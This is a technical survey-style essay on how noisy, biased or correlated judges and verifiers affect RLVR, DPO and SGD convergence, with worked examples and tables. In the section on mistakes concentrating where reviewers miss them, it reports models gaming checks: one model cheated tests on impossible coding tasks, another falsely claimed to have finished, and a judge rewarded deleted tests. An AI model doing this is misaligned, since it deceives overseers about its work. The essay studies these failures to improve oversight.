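Programs that compare answers with a stored solution mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% were correct, often in an unexpected format. Models used as judges tend to make the opposite error and accept too many answers. Gupta and Joshi also report that one model judging without a stored solution correctly rejected 68% of a weak system's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong system's. A bias measured on today's system may therefore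 be much larger on its successor. Choosing outputs for review non-randomly can also introduce bias, even if the judge has none.

### Judges who share their mistakes

Adding more judges helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Split each judge's error on an output into a part that all the judges share, with variance *S*, and an individual part, with variance *P*. The average of *m* judges then has an error variance of

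*S* + *P*/*m*,

which never falls below *S*. If ρ is the correlation between two judges' errors, equal to *S*/(*S* + *P*), then *m* judges are worth *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones.

Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models, used as judges, provide about two effective votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 in the formula. Even an unlimited number of judges this correlated would be equivalent to only about 2.3 independent ones (1/0.44). Attempts to correct for the correlation have had mixed results. One method beat majority voting on most benchmarks, but in another study such methods closed at most 11% of the gap between correlated and independent votes. Neither study tested its methods in training.

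Errors that judges share can still cancel in an average over many outputs if they vary from output to output. They are more dangerous in training, because a reward model can learn any pattern in them.

The same problem arises when people combine evidence about safety. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) imagine ten research papers, written by AI agents, that each give some evidence that the next model is safe. If all ten rely on the same unproven framework, they provide much less evidence than ten independent papers would. Bowkis and colleagues expect papers by AI agents to be more correlated in this way than papers by humans, because the agents share weights, training processes and data.

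### Majority votes

With several possible answers, developers often take the most common one. Vakada, Li and Ji (2026), in *Label-Free Steering*, give a bound on how often this fails. Suppose there are *K* possible answers and *G* independent votes, and let Δ be the probability of a vote for the right answer minus that of a vote for the most popular wrong one. If Δ is positive, then

P(wrong winner) ≤ (*K* − 1) e^(−*G*Δ²/2).

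The proof compares the right answer with one wrong answer at a time. Each vote adds 1 to the right answer's lead, subtracts 1 or leaves it unchanged, and on average it adds at least Δ. Hoeffding's inequality implies that the probability of having no lead after *G* votes is at most e^(−*G*Δ²/2). Summing this over the *K* − 1 wrong answers gives the bound.

Voting can pick the right answer even if that answer gets less than half of the votes, as long as it is the most common. If its lead is small, though, picking it reliably takes many votes. With four possible answers and a lead of 10 percentage points, the upper bound on the chance of picking a wrong answer is uninformative at 100 votes but falls to 2% at 1,000.

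If the most common answer among judges is wrong, then by the same argument, adding more judgements makes the vote almost certain to be wrong. The table shows the probability that a majority vote is wrong on a yes-or-no question.

| Votes | Each vote is right 60% of the time | Each vote is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 35% | 65% |
| 11 | 25% | 75% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% |

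Average accuracy can hide this. If 80% of questions are easier and 20% are harder, going from one vote per question to 101 cuts the overall error rate from 44% to 21%. Almost all the remaining errors are on the harder questions, where the majority now nearly always picks the wrong answer.

Some developers train a model on its own majority votes, with no outside judge. Vakada and colleagues did this by adjusting only about 100,000 of a model's seven billion parameters. Accuracy rose from 46% to 77% on 500 maths problems, and from 46% to 71% on 4,500 problems outside the training set. The votes can be useful even when the winning answer is wrong. In an earlier experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, only 37% of the winning answers were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Most wrong answers didn't match the wrong winner, so they correctly received no reward.

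Longer training can remove this protection, because it makes the winning answer more common whether or not it is right. In one run that the survey describes, reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps while the reward kept rising. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also found that majority-vote rewards eventually spiked and performance then dropped.

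### When noise turns into bias

Judge noise averages out only if the training method averages it, and picking the highest-scoring response does not. Suppose sixteen responses are equally good and their scores have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The top response's score will be about 0.18 too high on average, because its noise was the most favourable. With 100 responses, the excess rises to 0.25. More judgements do reduce this error, provided they go to the same responses. Averaging four per response would halve it.

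RLVR algorithms often subtract the average score of a group of answers from each answer's score, then divide by the group's standard deviation. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, point out that two kinds of noise with the same effect on average scores can have different effects after this division.

Suppose eight answers each get a pass-or-fail verdict, and each verdict has a 10% chance of being flipped. If the verdicts can only flip together, a flip reverses the push that a correct answer receives, so the average push is 80% of its noise-free size. If each verdict flips independently, the average is 82% when four answers are correct, but only 70% when one is. Independent noise therefore weakens learning most on hard questions, where correct answers are rare.

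Plesner and colleagues compared these kinds of noise on short Python problems, scoring each program by the share of unit tests it passed. At a 10% noise rate, the best score was about 0.89 when errors were shared across a group of answers and 0.85 to 0.86 when they were independent. Training with correct scores reached 0.90. Most settings had only two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

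### Label noise in preference training

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, studied random flips for a family of methods that includes DPO. They proved that the error on new comparisons stays close to zero for flip rates up to

½ − *C*((2 + γ)/γ)√(log *N*/*N*),

where *N* is the number of comparisons, *C* is a constant, and γ measures how tightly each of two kinds of prompt clusters in the model's internal representation. With enough well-separated data, the tolerable flip rate approaches one half. The proof assumes that training stops early and that the two clusters are far enough apart. In experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, the effect of noise also depended on how the data was distributed.

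The result covers random flips only. Wu's reward models lost nearly all their signal when the flips fell on the closest pairs. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) had already found that a small amount of noise hurts classifiers more when it depends on the features of the examples. In that paper, flips on the clearest examples did the most harm, the opposite of Wu's result. Both results support the claim that the structure of the noise matters, but neither gives a general rule for which structure is worst.

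### Reinforcement learning with imperfect checkers

The theory of random errors in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes a checker by its false-positive rate (the share of bad outputs that pass) and its false-negative rate (the share of good outputs that fail). Subtracting both from 1 gives sensitivity + specificity − 1, and errors multiply a true difference by this factor. According to Gupta and Joshi, the theory predicts that learning slows when the factor is positive, drifts aimlessly when it is zero, and collapses when it is negative.

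Several experiments found that training tolerates substantial random noise. Plesner and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on 374 Python problems and tested it on 90 others. During training, they reversed all the scores in randomly chosen groups. The average test score stayed within one point of the noise-free result at noise rates up to 20%, and was two points lower at 30%. The 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the experiment does not rule out a modest loss.

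Gupta and Joshi report that, in work by Lv and colleagues, a Qwen model reached 72% on a maths benchmark with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 76% without noise. But a Llama model collapsed at a 30% noise rate, although the theory predicts only slower learning at that rate. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that training still worked well when 60% of the stored answers were wrong. When 90% were wrong, the result was worse than training on a single problem with a correct answer.

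Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute an earlier report that training on wrong answers reduces accuracy only slightly. They rechecked the answers used in that study and found that at least 16% were correct. They removed these and trained a Qwen maths model on the rest, which were all mistakes the same model had made. Its accuracy was 8 to 10 points lower than with correct answers, and no better than when they rewarded it only for putting its answer in a box.

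The researchers also looked at mistakes that people make. They checked 600 examples from a dataset that pairs questions with database queries, and corrected errors in 372 of them. Models trained on the original version were 5 to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected one.

Whether the system can produce the wrong answer may explain why the results differ. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that RLVR reinforces a wrong stored answer only if the model sometimes gives it. When the wrong answer is random, the model often never gives it and so learns nothing from the question, but it easily repeats its own mistakes. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the model earned 149% more reward on the wrong answers than on the correct ones.

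The question remains open. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* also used each model's most common wrong answer. Most models performed nearly as well with up to 30% of the answers wrong as with none wrong, and Qwen tolerated up to 70% on maths and science. Llama's performance declined at 50%, as did Qwen's on graph problems. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a small loss, since Zhu and Kang measured a loss of only 1.5 points at 10% noise.

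High tolerance in Qwen models is also somewhat suspect. Gupta and Joshi note that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. In one experiment, random rewards raised a Qwen maths model's score by 21 points, while models from other families improved little or got worse. The Qwen model could also complete many of the benchmark's problems from partial text, which suggests it had seen them before. Some of the apparent learning may therefore have come from earlier training.

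### Corrections that assume a known flip rate

*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) describes the general idea behind corrections for a known flip rate: change the training objective so that minimising it on noisy labels is equivalent to minimising the original on clean ones. The weighting of each recorded preference and its opposite is one such correction, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its general form for DPO as

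((1 − *a*)*L* − *aL*′)/(1 − 2*a*),

where *a* is the assumed flip rate, *L* is the loss on the recorded preference, and *L*′ is the loss on its opposite.

Suppose the true flip rate is *e* and the developer assumes it is *a*. On average, the true preference gets a weight of (1 − *e* − *a*)/(1 − 2*a*) and the false one gets (*e* − *a*)/(1 − 2*a*). If the developer assumes 10% when the true rate is 20%, the weights are 0.875 and 0.125, which is like training on data with a flip rate of 12.5%. If the developer assumes 30%, the weights are 1.25 and −0.25, and the negative weight means the objective rewards the model for becoming ever more extreme. Training still favours the right answer in both cases, but an overestimate makes training less stable.

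In experiments with real models, corrections for label noise show limited benefits. *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels in a safety dataset. The corrections slowed the decline in DPO's performance, but it still dropped noticeably at the higher rates. *Curriculum Loss* (2019) tested the effect of wrong estimates of the noise rate on a different noise-robust method, using handwritten digits. With 50% of labels corrupted, accuracy was 98.5% when the assumed rate was correct, 78.7% when it was half the true rate and 67.6% when it was one and a half times the true rate. With 20% corrupted, accuracy stayed above 96% at every assumed rate tested.

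*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two corrections for RLVR. The backward correction replaces each verdict *r* (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) with (*r* − *FP*)/(1 − *FP* − *FN*), where *FP* and *FN* are the false-positive and false-negative rates. Like the correction of an observed pass rate, it is right on average if the rates are right, but it magnifies noise. The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. It gives passes a weight of *FN* and fails a weight of *FN* − 1. Cai and colleagues estimate this rate during training by sending a random share of the rejected answers to a small judging model.

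The forward correction is less sensitive to a wrong rate than it looks. The two weights always differ by exactly 1, so a wrong estimate of the rate shifts both by the same amount, and in basic policy-gradient training this doesn't change the average direction of an update. For the same reason, knowing the rate can't improve that direction, so any benefit has to come from lower variance or other details of the algorithm. Egashira and colleagues similarly describe Cai's correction as effectively a change in step size.

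Both corrections assume that errors are random among outputs of the same true quality. Zhu and Kang found that the forward correction didn't help on wrong answers taken from a model's own mistakes, and Gupta and Joshi add that it failed even with the true noise rates. Nobody in their survey had tested either correction against errors that the system can learn to exploit.

Occasionally using a correct checker works better, but it has limits. When Egashira and colleagues used one every tenth step, runs that would have stalled mostly recovered. To prevent the "python" collapse, they had to use one every second step, and in most cases the models still kept producing the trigger alongside correct reasoning.

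### Do mistakes concentrate where reviewers miss them?

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the mistakes remaining after training on human approval are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and penalise, but those they overlook receive no penalty and may even earn approval. The paper is about AI agents that do safety research, where many conclusions are hard to check and acting on a wrong one could be catastrophic.

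Training on reviewers' judgements can make review less reliable even as it reduces the number of mistakes that reviewers miss. Suppose a system makes 80 obvious mistakes, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 20 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. They catch 74 of the 100 mistakes and miss 26. If training removes exactly the mistakes they catch, 8 obvious and 18 subtle ones remain. At the same catch rates, reviewers would catch only about 35% of the remaining mistakes, but they would miss 17 rather than 26.

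So concentration alone doesn't make the system worse. The system gets worse if training also creates new subtle mistakes, as with the blind-spot judge, who rewarded deleted tests more than honest attempts to fix the code. Even debate protocols that tolerate a fixed share of wrong judgements would be at risk if training could raise that share.

Bowkis and colleagues support their argument with examples of models producing misleading work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The researchers acknowledge that many such errors are currently fairly easy to catch. The examples do not show that reviewers catch a smaller share of mistakes as training goes on.

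The more direct evidence comes from models used as judges. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a weak model judged medical answers against a list of criteria. Of the criteria it newly credited during training, the share it credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend. In another experiment, 43% of the reward a system had gained disappeared when the researchers rephrased its answers, so much of the gain depended on wording.

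In one counterexample, incomplete unit tests for Python problems passed some wrong programs, which raised the training reward by about eight points. But the share of wrongly passed programs did not grow over 800 steps, so the system apparently never learned to exploit the gaps in the tests. Accuracy on new problems was unaffected.

The evidence for concentration is therefore fairly good for weak judging models but mostly indirect for human reviewers. In either case, an error rate measured for a judge before training may not hold afterwards. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false positives and false negatives separately, on the system's own outputs, at the start and end of training.

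## Whether training converges on noisy and biased signals

A training run makes thousands of updates, each based on a new, imperfect estimate of the gradient. Researchers use convergence theory to work out whether these updates lead to the system that target judgements would have produced, and how many it takes.

In the theory, training minimises a loss *f*(*x*), where *x* is the system's parameters. For oversight, the loss is how far the system falls short according to target judgements. The excess loss is the current loss minus the lowest possible loss.

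### What convergence means

*A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD* (Demidovich, Sokolov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three meanings of convergence: the expected excess loss approaches zero, the parameters approach the best parameters, or the gradient approaches zero.

Which convergence guarantees can be proved depends on the shape of the loss. A loss is convex if a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Any point where the gradient of a convex loss is zero is a global minimum. A strongly convex loss also curves upwards everywhere at least as much as some fixed parabola, so it has exactly one minimum, and a small gradient means the minimum is close.

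Neural network losses are non-convex and can have many local minima. Finding the lowest is intractable in general, so convergence proofs usually show only that the gradient becomes small. The gradient can become small near a poor local minimum or a saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Convergence in this sense means that training has stopped making progress, and the resulting system may still be bad.

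### Step sizes and rates without bias

SGD goes back to a 1951 paper by Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro. They proved that such a scheme converges when the estimates are right on average, the problem is well behaved, and the step sizes *g*₁, *g*₂, *g*₃, … meet two conditions:

*g*₁ + *g*₂ + *g*₃ + … = ∞ and *g*₁² + *g*₂² + *g*₃² + … < ∞.

The first condition, that the step sizes have an infinite sum, lets the parameters move any distance from their starting point. The second, that the squared step sizes have a finite sum, makes the effect of the noise shrink to zero, because each update adds noise with a variance proportional to its squared step size. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both conditions, since their sum grows without limit and their squares add up to about 1.64. A constant step size violates the second condition.

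The simplest strongly convex loss is *x*²/2, which has gradient *x* and its minimum at 0. Suppose each gradient estimate is *x* plus independent noise *e*ₖ with variance *s*². With a step size of 1/*k*, update *k* is

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *x*ₖ − (*x*ₖ + *e*ₖ)/*k*, or *k* *x*ₖ₊₁ = (*k* − 1)*x*ₖ − *e*ₖ.

Adding up the second form over *T* updates cancels all the intermediate values and leaves

*x* = −(*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*_T)/*T*.

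The remaining distance from the minimum is the average of the noise, so its variance is *s*²/*T*. In this case SGD is equivalent to averaging *T* judgements.

For less simple losses, the standard results give the following rates, leaving out logarithmic factors.

| Loss | Quantity that the bound limits | Order after *T* updates | Updates needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | Expected squared distance from the minimum | 1/*T* | 2 times as many |
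| Convex | Expected excess loss, at the average of the parameters over the run | 1/√*T* | 4 times as many |
| Non-convex | Expected squared length of the gradient, averaged over the run | 1/√*T* | 4 times as many |

Chen and Luss (2018), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Biased but Consistent Gradient Estimators*, summarise the two convex rates. The non-convex rate follows from a bound that Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, prove for a constant step size *g*. Without bias, the average squared gradient is at most

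2*F*/(*gT*) + *gLs*²,

where *F* is the excess loss at the start and *L* measures smoothness. (Moving the parameters by some distance changes the gradient by at most *L* times that distance.) Small steps make the first term large because the system has hardly moved, while large steps let in noise through the second. The best compromise is a step size proportional to 1/√*T*, which makes both terms equal and gives a total of 2√(2*FLs*²/*T*). Since this bounds the squared gradient, halving the gradient itself can take sixteen times as many updates.

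### The error floor in one dimension

Now add a bias. Let *x* be how much longer the system's answers are than the overseer would endorse, in some convenient unit, so that 0 is best. Judges in a hurry consistently favour short answers, which adds *b* = 0.1 to every gradient estimate. With a constant step size *g*, each update is

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ − *g*(*x*ₜ + *b* + *e*ₜ).

Writing *y* for *x* + *b* turns this into *y*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *g*)*y*ₜ − *ge*ₜ. The average of *y* shrinks by the factor 1 − *g* at every update, so *x* settles around −*b*, and the answers end up 0.1 units too short. Around that point the noise keeps *x* moving. Its variance *V* has settled once an update leaves it unchanged, which requires

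*V* = (1 − *g*)²*V* + *g*²*s*², and so *V* = *gs*²/(2 − *g*).

The mean squared distance from the minimum is therefore *b*² + *gs*²/(2 − *g*). This is the error floor, the lowest level training can reach at a given step size, noise and bias. The table uses *s*² = 1 for a single judgement and assumes that judgements in the same update are independent.

| Step size | Judgements per update | Squared bias | Variance | Typical distance from minimum | Updates to halve the distance to −*b* |
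|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.333 | 0.59 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.053 | 0.25 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.12 | 69 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.12 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 16 | 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.10 | 69 |

Smaller steps reduce the variance but slow training. Using more judgements per update also reduces it, but requires more judging. Neither changes the squared bias, so the typical distance never falls below 0.1.

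Shrinking the steps during training doesn't remove the bias either. With steps of 1/*k*, the earlier calculation gives *x* equal to −*b* minus the average noise, and a mean squared distance of *b*² + *s*²/*T*. This is the same formula as for an estimated pass rate, except that *T* counts updates instead of judgements.

### Bias that shrinks with the gradient and bias that does not

Ajalloeian and Stich extend this to losses with many parameters. They split the gradient estimate into the true gradient, a bias and noise that averages to zero, and they assume that

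squared length of the bias ≤ *m* × squared length of the true gradient + *b*²,

with *m* below 1. The first part allows a bias that fades as the system approaches a solution. The second allows one that stays.

If *b* is zero, training still reaches the exact solution, because the bias is always shorter than the gradient and so the average update still points downhill. Training needs about 1/(1 − *m*) times as many updates as it would without bias, or 1/(1 − *m*)² times as many when noise is the main obstacle.

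Random flips are a bias of this harmless kind, at least when training uses the verdicts directly as rewards. A flip rate of 20% multiplies the expected gradient by 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. The bias is therefore 40% of the gradient and points the opposite way, so *m* = 0.16 and *b* = 0. Training reaches the same point as it would without flips, but takes longer. A judge's preference for tidy comments, however, still biases the gradient when the code is as good as it can be, so it counts towards *b*.

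When *b* is not zero, the result depends on how the loss relates to its gradient. Ajalloeian and Stich use the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the squared gradient is at least 2*μ* times the excess loss for some positive *μ*. Some non-convex losses satisfy it. The expected excess loss then shrinks by a constant factor per update until it reaches a floor of at most

(*b*² + *gLs*²)/(2*μ*(1 − *m*)).

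In the one-dimensional case *L* and *μ* are both 1 and *m* is 0, so the formula gives (*b*² + *gs*²)/2. The exact value is (*b*² + *gs*²/(2 − *g*))/2. The theorem's bias term is therefore exact, and its noise term is about twice the true value when steps are small.

For general non-convex losses, the same approach leaves a squared gradient of up to *b*²/(1 − *m*). No proof can improve on this bound without further assumptions, because Ajalloeian and Stich construct a case that attains it. Training stops where the *estimated* gradient is zero, which is where the true gradient exactly cancels the bias. Training reaches this level in a finite number of updates, and further training on the same signal is wasted.

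But a small gradient doesn't guarantee a small loss, as one of their examples shows. The loss equals |*x*| outside the interval from −1 to 1, and the bias adds −2 to every gradient estimate. To the right of 1, the true gradient is 1 but the estimate is −1, so each update moves *x* further from the minimum and the loss grows without limit. The bound on the gradient still holds, because the slope there never exceeds 1.

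In their first experiment, Ajalloeian and Stich minimised a difficult ten-parameter quadratic loss with a constant step size of 0.01, adding a bias of 0, 0.001 or 0.1 to the gradient, with and without noise. The 0.001 bias made a visible difference only without noise, while the 0.1 bias alone determined the level at which the loss stopped falling. A developer who compares training runs at a noisy stage could therefore miss a bias that will limit the final result.

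They also tested biases that come from compressing the gradient, which developers do to reduce communication between machines. Keeping only the largest tenth of the entries slowed training on the quadratic loss but led to the same final error. With ResNet18, an image classifier, they kept the largest 1% and again reached the usual training error, but more slowly. Training was much slower when they kept a random 1%. The classifier runs used momentum, which carries over part of the previous update, and the theorems don't cover this. None of these experiments involved judges, so they support the mathematics but don't show what kind of bias judges have.

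### A more general theorem

Demidovich and colleagues compare eight earlier sets of assumptions about biased gradients and propose a weaker one, called biased ABC, that each of the others implies. It has two parts. The first concerns the inner product of the true gradient and the average estimate, which measures how far an average update goes downhill:

inner product ≥ *α* × squared gradient − *c*.

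The second limits the size of the estimates, noise included:

average squared estimate ≤ 2*A* × excess loss + *B* × squared gradient + *C*.

For any smooth loss and a constant step size *g* of at most *α*/(*LB*), the smallest expected squared gradient over *T* updates is then at most

2(1 + *LAg*²)^*T* *F*/(*αgT*) + *LCg*/*α* + *c*/*α*.

The first term is what remains of the starting error *F*. It contains a factor that can grow exponentially with *T*, because a higher loss brings more noise, which can raise the loss further. A step size of 1/√(*LAT*) keeps this factor below *e*, and the term then falls as 1/√*T*. The second term is the effect of persistent noise and shrinks as the step size does. The third depends on neither the step size nor the number of updates.

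Ajalloeian and Stich's assumptions correspond to *α* = (1 − *m*)/2 and *c* = *b*²/2, so the last term is *b*²/(1 − *m*), the same floor as before. The more general theorem therefore doesn't reduce the problem of bias, but it shows that the floor holds as an upper limit in more situations.

Demidovich and colleagues point out that a developer may not know how likely each example is to enter the sample. Averaging the gradients of the sampled examples is then reasonable, but generally biased. This problem can arise in everyday oversight when reviewers see only the outputs that users complained about, even if every verdict is correct. The paper's main experiment gave all examples the same probability, so it doesn't test this case.

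Some of the error floors in this literature come from weaknesses in the proofs, so an upper bound that stays above zero is not evidence that the error does. For strongly convex losses, Demidovich and colleagues also bound the distance from the best parameters, but their bound includes a term that no step size removes. In the one-dimensional example without bias, this term is at least four times the noise variance, while the exact calculation shows that the parameter's variance goes to zero with the step size.

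### Estimates whose bias fades with sample size

An estimate can be biased at every sample size and still approach the right value as the sample grows. An estimator is consistent if the probability that it misses by more than any fixed margin goes to zero as the sample grows. Chen and Luss give examples to show that being consistent and being unbiased are separate properties. The first of *N* measurements is an unbiased estimate of the mean, but it doesn't get more accurate as *N* grows. The average squared deviation from the sample mean underestimates the variance by a fraction 1/*N* on average, yet it is consistent.

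Converting votes on a comparison into scores gives a consistent but biased estimate. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two outputs' scores is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that a judge prefers the first. If *p* is 80%, the difference is 1.39. A developer who puts the observed share of votes into the formula will overestimate this difference on average, because the curve gets steeper towards 100%, so a share that is too high raises the estimate by more than a share that is too low by the same amount reduces it. The average overestimate is about 0.02 with 100 votes and 0.002 with 1,000, which is much smaller than the random error of about 0.25 and 0.08.

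Chen and Luss prove that SGD with consistent gradient estimates can, with high probability, match the usual 1/*T* rate on strongly convex losses. They developed the result for neural networks on graphs, where an unbiased gradient for one node may require data from most of the graph.

Their result is stated in terms of the number of updates, *T*, but the number of samples needed grows faster than *T*. The relative error of each gradient estimate has to shrink in proportion to 1/*T*. If the error falls with the square root of the sample size, as it does for averages, a run with ten times as many updates needs about a hundred times as many samples per update.

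### Many evaluators per comparison

In *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Kline and Wei (2026) prove a convergence rate for training directly on human votes, without a reward model. The system must be as helpful as possible while staying above a minimum level of harmlessness. In each round, *M* evaluators compare pairs of its behaviours on both criteria, and *M* evaluators judge single behaviours as harmless or not. The algorithm converts the shares of votes into score differences, as in the example above. It then updates the policy, along with a weight that rises when harmlessness is below the minimum and falls when it is above.

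After *T* rounds, the average shortfall in helpfulness is at most of the order

1/√*T* + *L*√(log *M*/*M*) + *δ*^*H*/(1 − *δ*),

and the same bound applies to the shortfall in harmlessness. Here *L* measures how strongly an error in the vote share affects the score. The last term arises because evaluators see only the first *H* steps of a behaviour that could go on indefinitely, with each later step counting *δ* times as much as the one before. For the values in the paper's simulation, *δ* = 0.9 and *H* = 80, it is only 0.002.

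Liu and colleagues call the middle term the bias of human feedback, but unlike systematic error, it vanishes as the number of evaluators grows. It combines the random error in a share of *M* votes with the slight distortion from converting that share into a score. The proof assumes that every evaluator answers according to the true preferences, with a known rule for how often they choose the better option. If all evaluators favoured short answers, the middle term would still vanish as more were added, but the preference for short answers would remain, and the bound would describe convergence to what the evaluators prefer.

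Making the removable error as small as the first term requires *M* to grow in proportion to *T* log *T*. Ignoring constants, that is about 92,000 evaluators per query for a run of 10,000 rounds. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with few evaluators and adding more later, when accuracy matters more.

Their simulation suggests that the theory may be too pessimistic here. The simulated environment had ten states and four possible actions, and a formula generated the votes. Going from 16 to 64 evaluators brought most of the improvement in helpfulness, and 256 did almost no better than 64, although √(log *M*/*M*) falls by over 40% from 64 to 256. The number of evaluators barely affected the harmlessness results. But even 64 evaluators is a lot, because a single round takes 5,184 votes with one pair of behaviours for each combination of state and action. A second algorithm, which needs far fewer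 comparisons per round, converged much more slowly and gained more from extra evaluators.

### Regret when judges deviate from the ideal

Other theoretical work measures regret, the system's total shortfall during training compared with the best possible policy. This measure suits systems that people use during training, because it includes the mistakes made along the way.

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) includes systematic error in such a bound. In each of *K* episodes, *M* sources compare the system's behaviour with that of a fixed reference system. The sources may be people, reward models or simple rules. Each source's probability of preferring the system's behaviour may differ from an ideal judge's. For each source, these differences must total no more than a budget *ω* over all the episodes.

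Shi and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret is of order √(*K*/*M*) + *ω* if the system knows how its actions affect its environment. They also prove that no algorithm can have a worst-case regret lower than the larger of these two terms. Adding more sources reduces only the first term.

The lower bound comes from an example with two actions. The ideal judge would prefer the better action's result to the reference 55% of the time and the other action's result 50% of the time, but the actual judges choose at random in both cases. Their verdicts therefore contain no information about which action is better, however many judges there are. Averaged over the two possibilities for which action is better, any algorithm picks the worse one half the time. Over 10,000 episodes it loses 0.05 × 5,000 = 250, half of the budget of 500 that such judges can use up.

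Ignoring the deviations can lead to much higher regret. Shi and colleagues describe a standard algorithm that pools all the labels, treats them as unbiased and tries whatever might be best given the remaining uncertainty. Because it underestimates that uncertainty, it can rule out the true reward function and keep following the biased labels. Its regret can reach the order of *ω*√*K*, up to the maximum of *K*. Their algorithm avoids this by giving less weight to comparisons on which the reward functions that remain plausible disagree most. The table compares the two algorithms for 10,000 episodes and four sources, leaving out constants and logarithms.

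| Budget *ω* | Average deviation per comparison (points) | Regret with weighting | Worst case when ignoring deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 60 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 100 | 5,000 |
| 500 | 5 | 550 | 10,000 |

Weighting cannot make up for deviations that persist. If judges are off by 5 points on every comparison, *ω* is 0.05*K*. In the worst case, regret then grows in proportion to *K*, so the shortfall per episode does not shrink toward zero. This is another form of the error floor. Avoiding it requires judges whose average deviation shrinks over time, and the algorithm does nothing to reduce that deviation.

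The method also needs an upper limit on *ω* in advance, and the guarantee can fail if the true value is higher. Shi and colleagues suggest √(*K*/*M*) as a default. In the table's example, this would assume that the judges are off by no more than half a point on average, which is very optimistic for human preferences. The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how the algorithm would perform on real labels.

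### How the assumptions fit real training

Classical SGD draws its examples from a fixed distribution, whereas a system that learns from judgements produces its own data, which changes with every update. If every update uses fresh outputs from the current system, their expected quality is still a fixed function of the system's parameters, and methods exist for estimating that function's gradient without bias. Training adds bias when it reuses old outputs, relies on a reward model trained only on old outputs, or receives judgements late. Ajalloeian and Stich mention delayed gradients as an example that their assumptions don't fit, since the bias then depends on past gradients as well as the current one.

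Collecting new data as the system changes can speed up learning. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares DPO on a fixed set of comparisons with DPO on new outputs from the current system in each round. The analysis uses a coverage number *C*, which is large if the initial system rarely produces the kinds of output that the target system would. With fixed data, reaching an error of *ε* takes on the order of *C*/*ε*² comparisons. With fresh data, each round improves the system, so its next outputs are more informative. The number of rounds then grows only with the logarithm of 1/*ε*, provided each round has enough comparisons.

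Suppose *C* is 1,000, the target error is 0.1 and the best parameters lie within a distance of 5 from the start. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors in the batch size, fixed data would take 100,000 comparisons, and fresh data about four rounds of 2,500. Progress is rapid until random error in the comparisons becomes the main limit. After that, halving the error takes the usual fourfold increase in comparisons per round. Kim and colleagues prove this for a simple class of models and assume a judge who follows the true preferences. They note that with any other judge, the system converges to that judge's preferences. Fresh data therefore solves the problem of an outdated sample but does not reduce systematic error.

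Bounded variance is plausible for the verdicts but doubtful for the gradients. A yes-or-no verdict has a variance of at most 0.25, but a direct gradient estimate multiplies the verdict by a measure of how strongly each parameter affects the output's probability, which can be large for long or unlikely outputs. Reusing old outputs increases the variance further, because training corrects for changes in the system by weighting each old output by its new probability divided by its old one. An output that has become 100 times as likely gets a weight of 100 and may dominate the update. The newer theorems partly allow for this, because they permit noise that grows with the gradient or the loss.

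Smoothness determines how large a step is safe. In the one-dimensional case, a step size above 2 makes every update overshoot by more than the distance it was meant to correct, so *x* diverges even without noise or bias. The loss can still be smooth when verdicts jump from fail to pass, because training changes the probability of each output gradually and the loss averages over outputs. But nobody knows *L* for a large network, and it may vary greatly between regions. Developers choose step sizes by experiment and use optimisers with momentum, so the theorems explain the direction of an effect better than its size.

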